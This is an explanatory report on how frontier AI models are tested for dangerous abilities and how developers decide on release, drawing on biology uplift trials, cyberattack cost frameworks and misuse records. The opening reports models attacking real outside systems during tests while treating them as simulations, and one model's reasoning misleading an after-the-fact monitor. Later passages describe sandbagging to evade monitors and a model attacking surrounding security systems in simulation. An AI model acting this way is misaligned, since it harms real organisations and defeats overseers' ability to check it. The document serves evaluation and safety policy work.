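Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its work with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic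 has studied that case less closely.

Testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested. Here, models behaved badly in the real world while treating it as a test. Making tests more realistic may reduce the first problem but worsen the second, because a model that often sees convincing simulated targets has less reason to think a realistic target is real.

Closing an accidental internet connection doesn't remove the conflict. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

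*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, the Washington think tank that worked on the crisis benchmarks, argues that safe tests can't and shouldn't perfectly reproduce real military systems, laboratories or crises. It also argues that testers should disclose the resulting limits. A model tested on a closed network may do worse than an attacker's model would, because it can't reach outside software and information. Testers can recover some realism by copying what the model needs into the network beforehand.

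Testers can also state which systems the model may attack. Anthropic thinks this would probably have kept Claude from going onto the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic found that a similar monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead it. Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

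OpenAI is training models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task looks broken or impossible. This should make tests safer, but it could also lower scores, because a model might give up on a task that was merely hard. Testers will have to record when and why a model stopped, and sometimes let it try again.

### What a negative result can support

After a failed test, testers can say that a particular version of a model, with certain tools and a certain budget, didn't do a particular task. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim of this kind instead of a capability score. With enough attempts, testers can also put an upper limit on the model's success rate. If twenty independent attempts all failed, for example, the rate would be below about 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the same prompt, tools and budget.

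A failure is more reassuring if the model rarely refused, further training didn't help, and its score stopped rising well before the budget ran out. If the model also fails much easier versions of the task, better elicitation is less likely to make it succeed at the dangerous version. A near miss is not very reassuring, especially with an open-weights model, which nobody can withdraw.

Using several kinds of tester helps because they tend to notice different causes of failure. For example, a weapons scientist might spot a badly posed question, and a machine-learning engineer might notice that a budget ran out. How much this reduces doubt about what a model can do depends on how independent the testers are. If two teams each have a 50 per cent chance of missing an ability and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 25 per cent of the time. But if both would miss it for the same reason,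 such as working with a version of the model that refuses, the figure stays at 50 per cent.

Even very different testers can all fail to think of the right test. Anthropic tested its models in-house and with outside partners, but its pre-release checks showed no misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. It had never set the models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was a simulation and signs that it was real.

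## Whether a good test score means real danger

Even if a model scores very well when testers bring out everything it can do, whether anyone comes to harm still depends on who is using it and what else they have. Someone building a weapon needs materials, equipment and a place to work. They also need manual skill, much of which people learn by practice and can't easily write down (researchers call this tacit knowledge). Bigger projects also need organisation, such as reliable colleagues, years of funding or, for propaganda, an audience.

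The same model can therefore matter a great deal to one person and very little to another. If a project has five steps that must all succeed, a novice with a 50 per cent chance at each step has about a 3 per cent chance overall (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance at one step to 90 per cent, the novice's overall chance rises to about 6 per cent. An expert might already have a 90 per cent chance at four of the steps and a 50 per cent chance at the fifth. The same help with the fifth step would raise the expert's overall chance from about 33 to 59 per cent. Someone who can't get an essential material has no chance with or without the model. A test of the one skill would give the model the same score in all three cases. Real projects are messier than this example, because people can repeat a failed step.

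### Six questions about a test score

CSIS's August 2026 essay on testing describes the problem as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise and resources the actor can use to reach it. A state or criminal organisation starts with many rungs and a novice with few, and AI may add some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

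The essay lists six things an evaluation should establish. The table applies them to Anthropic's test of how well models can work out where people's photographs were taken. The best models beat top players of a location-guessing game, but the players saw different pictures.

| Question | Evidence from the photograph test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What is the harm, and when does it become feasible? | The distance between each guess and the true location | How close is close enough: a police force may only need the city, but a stalker needs the building |
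| Who is the actor, and what do they already have? | None, though Anthropic has in mind small groups and states that are short of analysts | How well a given person or agency does with its present tools, such as reverse image search |
| Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken? | Recognising places, which used to take a trained person's time | Whether this is what holds the actor back |
| What changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise? | Accuracy over thousands of pictures | The time saved, and whether users can tell a good guess from a bad one |
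| Which human steps and physical limits remain? | None | How hard it is to find the right account, check the guess and arrive before the person has moved |
| Does the ability also help defenders? | None | Whether people could use it to see what their own pictures reveal before posting them |

The test is fairly informative about the third question and partly informative about the fourth. Even on those questions, its conditions may make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as close-ups, so a stalker working through a real account would probably see a lower success rate. But the models had no search tools and saw one picture at a time, while a stalker may have hundreds of pictures of the same person. If a model places one picture in four within a kilometre, it has about a 76 per cent chance of placing at least one of five unrelated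 pictures that closely (1 − 0.75⁵), though the stalker wouldn't know which of the five guesses to believe.

Researchers could answer more of the questions with a trial. They could recruit volunteers who agree to be searched for, and randomly give some of the searchers a model as well as ordinary search tools. They would then record who found the right building, how long it took and how many wrong addresses the searchers were confident about. They would still learn little about defenders from such a trial. Anthropic concedes that nobody yet understands well whether models can give defenders an advantage in privacy and physical security, as they can in cybersecurity.

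### Writing instructions and following them

Biology has some of the best evidence on uplift, because researchers there have compared people who had a model with people who didn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, meaning step-by-step instructions for producing a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

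The figure of 4.7 compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the group with a model was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high. If half the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be 82 per cent.

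The institute scores AI-generated protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. This makes "feasible" a stricter standard than "convincing to read". But the study didn't test whether the non-experts could follow the protocols they produced.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large effect in other work done at a computer. One group of ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another group of 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did longer tasks that involved programming. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone did better than the novices who used them, which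 suggests that the novices sometimes overruled good answers or failed to ask for them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that, unlike the previous two studies, required participants to do laboratory work. People with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex task, using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The pilot was too small to measure an effect reliably.

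### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were novices in laboratory work but not necessarily in biology.

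Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended.

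The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the virus used can't copy itself unaided and is generally simpler to build than influenza.

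Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure, which was how many people completed all three of the middle tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant. The difference in growing cells among all participants narrowly missed significance. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was significant, but Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result is only suggestive. The group with models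 also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The trial found no significant effect, which is much weaker evidence than a finding of no effect. The confidence interval for the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because hardly anyone in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

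Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the group with AI succeeded than of the group without it. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, and the effect was probably hard to see in the main results because so few people finished the tasks.

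### Why the laboratory result was so much smaller

The participants lacked more than knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what to do by hand. Participants with models also had trouble recognising mistakes. For the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who followed these suggestions submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

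Some of the shortfall may come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Yet those who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Neither finding shows whether using a model more affects success, because struggling participants may ask for more help, and determined ones may both ask more and work harder.

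In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability together with people's skill in using it. If the public becomes more skilled, or somebody builds better tools around the same model, the trial will have underestimated what the model makes possible. Benchmarks tend to overestimate what a novice could do with a model, because experts typically write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use.

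As in other trials of this kind, participants didn't have to find a laboratory or materials. They were also paid by the hour and could attempt most tasks separately instead of working through one project from start to finish. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated both novices in general and the models. In a companion survey, they predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and both figures were too high. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. A developer that had asked the same experts what keeps novices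 out might therefore have built its tests around the wrong barrier.

Models have advanced a great deal since August 2025, so the trial can't establish how much today's models would help. It does give researchers a baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone, which specialists had disagreed about. Repeating the trial would be affordable. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Staff time was scarcer than money, as four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Developers released four new leading models while it was running.

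Trials of experts would be harder still, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. These trials may also matter more, since experts already have most of the skills they need. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The work took experienced scientists, customised models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is poor evidence about novices, but it does suggest that AI can give a capable laboratory new abilities.

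Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case of physical barriers limiting the danger, since no model can supply enriched uranium or an industrial plant. David Allison and Stephen Herzog, two researchers cited by CSIS, argue that AI could nevertheless lower the knowledge barrier for a state that already has nuclear scientists and facilities. A test with novices would miss that danger.

### The costly steps in a cyberattack

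Materials are a much smaller obstacle to a cyberattack, because nearly all the work is done on computers. The expense is skilled people's time. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, therefore propose measuring how much a model could reduce the cost of an attack.

They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, that Google's threat researchers had catalogued. They used these attempts and records of past break-ins to help choose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and attacks on previously unknown software flaws, favouring kinds that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They compare these seven to the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation. Testers could price the same attacks again as models improve to see whether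 attacking is becoming cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages of an attack that took at least a tenth of the total effort. Ten Google security experts studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards and estimated how much effort each stage would take a typical Google security specialist without AI tools.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
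|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Preparing the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Getting them to the target | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3% |
| Controlling it from outside | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Stealing, spying or destroying | 5 of 13 | 18% |

These shares limit how much a model can reduce the cost of an attack by helping with only one stage. If a model made preparing tools free but helped with nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. A model that halved the cost of every stage would save more, even though it excelled at none of them. Testers who examine only how well a model exploits weaknesses, which gets much of the attention, could therefore miss most of the savings.

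The estimates are rough. Only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the attacks, and a single very expensive case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, accounts for much of the last row. A more basic problem is that the estimates assume a trained professional's costs. A model that can prepare the tools makes an attack possible for an amateur who couldn't prepare them at all, and a percentage of a professional's budget doesn't measure that change.

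The final step was to give a model 50 hacking challenges, each linked to at least one bottleneck. The challenges were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, a score that is now only of historical interest because of newer models' results on Britain's practice networks. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring savings in time and effort, the central quantity in their framework, but they mainly report the share of challenges solved and leave those savings largely unmeasured.

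Researchers can measure the time a model saves by giving people the same challenges with and without it. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and people with technical training 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant. They also leave out people who didn't finish, and a model might help most by enabling people to finish at all. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up at least three times. The study thus measured a model with its safeguards, and someone using it without them would probably have been faster.

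### What real misuse adds

Records of misuse have an advantage over any trial because they involve people who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state espionage groups, criminals seeking money, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives.

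Anthropic judged uplift in its cyber cases by speed, scale and depth. One suspected espionage group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Criminals completed some break-ins within two or three hours. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and news outlets, and broke into at least 14. The same person built a database of stolen personal records so that others could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

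Anthropic concludes from cases like these that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case is striking but doesn't quite prove this, because investigators have to guess what an attacker would have achieved without Claude. Someone who writes custom tools and exploits an undocumented flaw may have been skilled to begin with. Anthropic compares these attackers with the teams that such campaigns used to need. That comparison is an informed judgement by people who study attackers, not a measurement like the one in the laboratory trial.

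The cases are stronger evidence about which obstacles remain. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. Anthropic also found that an operation could run with little supervision and do modest damage, while a person directed every step of some of the worst break-ins. None of the cyber operations depended on a wholly new technique. The change was that the labour cost less, much as Rodriguez and colleagues had expected.

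Two propaganda operations show the importance of distribution, which a model can't provide by itself. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, but real readers mostly ignored them. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wrote for a local radio station, which broadcast the material every day. Anthropic rated the agency's network at level two and the radio operation at level four on its six-level scale of reach. A test of persuasive writing could have given the model the same score for both, because the difference was the radio station. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic closed the agency's account before the sites had much time to find readers.

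A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators and compiled files on people, according to Axios. A religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. These governments already had the data and the power to act on it but were short of labour, so even a model with a middling test score removes their main bottleneck. All of the surveillance cases involved Claude models below Anthropic's most powerful class.

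### The limits of one company's records

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical, so they can't show what share of attempts succeed. The company sees only what people do with its own models. In influence operations, it relies on other platforms and public reporting to learn what happens after the material is released. Some of the numbers come from the users themselves. Anthropic couldn't verify the millions of artificial views that the builders of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform recorded on their own dashboard.

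Google's figure of 12,000 attempts to use AI has a similar limitation, since it depends on what one company's researchers could observe. Many of those attempts may also have led to nothing.

A lack of known misuse is especially hard to interpret. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its most powerful models, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the lack of cases, but fewer people also had access to some of these models, and a company is least likely to catch the most careful attackers. Some of those Anthropic did catch used access stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appeared under someone else's name.

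Users whom Anthropic bans can also use other models. The company has seen some switch to open models once its safeguards became too much trouble. Mali's government eventually ran its surveillance platform with other models on its own machines, where Anthropic could no longer see what it was doing.

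## What test results should decide about release

Banning a user achieves little if that person can continue with an open model on a private machine. A developer's best chance to prevent misuse often comes earlier, when it decides whether to release a model and to whom. It has to base that decision mostly on test results, so someone must first decide what should follow from a given score.

### From a score to a decision

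Ideally, a developer sets a capability threshold before testing. Testers then gather evidence, and the developer judges whether the model has reached the threshold, might have reached it, or clearly has not. The developer can then release the model normally, add safeguards, release it to selected users first, delay the release, or withhold the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares four kinds of threshold:

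| Kind | What it is based on | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computation used in training | Easy to measure | More computation doesn't always mean more risk |
| Capability | What the model can do | Closer to the danger than computing, and easier to measure than risk | Tests may measure the wrong ability |
| Outcome | How far the model helps to bring about a defined attack | Linked directly to harm | Complete, realistic scenarios are hard to write |
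| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Measures risk itself | Estimates are very uncertain |

Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in companies' cyber policies. They usually concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and its ability to carry out a whole attack without human help.

The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. One of Meta's is an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, which testers can check fairly directly by building such a network. Amazon's is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, and two people who agree on every score may still disagree about what counts as material. The policies also contain little about highly skilled attackers, which is a serious gap because help with one remaining step can matter more to an expert than to a novice.

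OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a developer turns several scores into one judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with scientists on four tests. Because the model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculates an upper estimate that counts every refusal as correct.

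| Test | Threshold, based on experts' scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

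Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds on the upper estimate, but only two on its plain scores. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. The upper estimate probably overstates what Astra knows, since it may have refused questions it couldn't have answered. But overestimating its knowledge is safer than underestimating it, because someone who gets past the refusals will have access to whatever the model was withholding.

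For biology, the next level, "Critical", covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests for that level, but OpenAI found most of those thresholds hard to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls its approach preliminary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without them noticing. That makes any low score a little less reassuring, though it doesn't mean Astra underperformed deliberately here.

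### Fixed limits and comparisons

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of danger that no model may exceed. The alternative is to judge marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what is already available.

The natural measure of a single release's effect is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people and keeps everyone else from using it. The developers of Apertus relied partly on this reasoning.

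However, the baseline moves with every release. Suppose each new model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the best one available, and every developer considers that increase acceptable. After ten releases, the danger is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although nobody approved a large increase. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and object to it most strongly for open-weights models.

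They accept some comparisons. A model crosses their own limit for CBRN weapons if it is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. Developers can't easily raise that baseline by releasing more models, so it works much like a fixed limit. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than whether a developer makes a comparison.

Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety, because tests miss abilities and safeguards fail. For open-weights models, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. This could be very strict on a single test. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the virology test above, so the threshold would be 11 per cent, which a model could pass without being able to guide anyone through real laboratory work. The rule makes more sense for a set of tests that includes practical tasks.

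They would set a lower limit for CBRN weapons abilities than for cyberattack abilities, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than a software patch. They also warn against treating every detectable increase in ability as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from looking for small increases. A small increase should lead to more testing instead.

### Warning lines and paired tests

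A single threshold gives no warning that a model is getting close to it, so a 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses two. A yellow line marks an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable outcome. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a model below both lines gets a routine release with continued monitoring, while one that crosses only the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

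The laboratory applied these lines to 18 open and closed models in July 2025. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattack. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Fourteen months later, OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating. OpenAI's scale differs from the laboratory's, but a developer that tests only once a year could easily miss the warning stage.

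*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes pairing capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model produces harmful answers or behaves harmfully. This EU study is about which models should face stricter legal duties, but a developer could use the same pairing to decide whether to release a model.

Under Vanschoren's proposal, every model would first go through fairly cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. To save money, specialised tests, such as those for CBRN weapons, would follow only for models that were more capable, raised warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses. But Vanschoren also argues that a model with mediocre general scores can still be dangerous, and the first round would exempt many such models from the specialised tests. Adding a short test of each dangerous ability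 to the first round would reduce this problem.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave it to a consortium of technology companies under Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an approved customer list that favoured companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software.

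This staged release gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The head start lasted only five months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. Its value depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in that time, not just how many they found.

In June, Anthropic took a different approach with its next models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic has kept this division since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, scored 75.3. The average reduction was therefore small, though it could be much larger for a virologist whose everyday questions resemble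 an attacker's.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

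The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had also promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on release procedures for current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

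### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure of the model's abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker protection.

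On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. One way to reach the level is to find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In one test, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

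The evidence from outside testers was more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these failures, or the word "many", to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one. The British network test later supported that choice.

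The rating delayed Astra, but OpenAI released it on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a program demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable when users had ordinary access, and 92 per cent when they had Daybreak Blue access. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so the safety of the release depends on the safeguards and on how well OpenAI checks who gets the fuller access.

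Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, account checks and monitors that can stop the model while it works. It acknowledges that the monitors for unauthorised behaviour may miss some cases or act too late.

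OpenAI also considered whether Astra might attack systems without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

Other frameworks could have led to a different decision from the same test results. Raman and colleagues would treat a model that can help create novel or highly sophisticated cyberattacks as an intolerable risk, and they argue that some such limits should apply regardless of safeguards. Astra would probably exceed that limit. Under the Shanghai framework, a developer may resume once it has reduced the risk enough, which is roughly what OpenAI says it did. In each case, the decision would depend on how much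 the decision-maker trusted the safeguards.

### Filters for weapons requests

Anthropic built its filters for conventional weapons in response to misuse, not because a model had reached a threshold. It concedes that the filters will be imperfect because the same engineering has harmless uses, but argues that imperfect filters are better than none.

Even a good filter can block many requests from innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million requests about drone software come from people building weapons. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones. Only about one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful.

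A second check can remove many of these mistakes. OpenAI uses one for biology and cyberattacks. A fast filter picks out conversations on these subjects, and a slower model checks whether the answer is dangerous. Anthropic could publish how often its weapons filters make each kind of error without revealing how to get round them. It could also set a threshold for conventional weapons, so that a rise in its drone scores would lead to stronger safeguards before the next case of misuse.

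### Why open weights change the decision

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but Moonshot couldn't recall a downloaded copy of Kimi or stop its owner from removing the safeguards. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights should therefore decide based on what the model can do after someone has altered it. Good results on a safety benchmark count for much less with an open-weight model than with a closed one.

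Waiting is also more valuable when a release can't be reversed. If a developer discovers a danger one month after releasing a closed model, it can limit the exposure to about a month. With open weights, the exposure continues for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and the model may become easier to alter as computing gets cheaper.

Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model launched in October 2026, to try to reduce its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points). Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals, but someone with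 suitable material could still train the model on it.

How safe Kimi K3.1 Pro looks on these scores depends on the baseline. It looks safer than the version Moonshot could have released, but much more dangerous than the one it had already released.

The case for openness is nevertheless strong. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, which they can rarely do with a closed one. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect. People defending small organisations can use it without applying to a vetting programme.

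Open weights also protect users from decisions made elsewhere. Anthropic switched off its models in June because of an order about nationality, and customers around the world lost access for more than two weeks. Nobody could have taken away an open model in that way. Competition from open models may also keep prices down and prevent a few companies from deciding alone who may use powerful AI.

Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous abilities. A developer could publish the weights of models that stay well below its thresholds even after hostile retraining, and offer more capable ones through its own servers until defenders have had time to prepare. This would still put security researchers at a disadvantage, since they are among the people who most need models with strong hacking skills. Hosted access for vetted researchers would help, but it would give them less independence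 than having the weights.

### Who decides

Developers still make most of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders judged them sufficient. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts thought third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97 per cent thought it was technically feasible to halt development or release as soon as a model crosses a threshold.

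In June, the US government showed that it can stop a release even though Executive Order 14409 does not give it that power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the use of export controls as an escalation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

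Export controls work quickly but are poorly suited to this job. They sort users by nationality, so the June order would have let a dangerous American keep access while a harmless foreign scientist lost it. The order also came before the government's deadline for its own cyber benchmark, so Anthropic could hardly have tested its models against an official threshold first.

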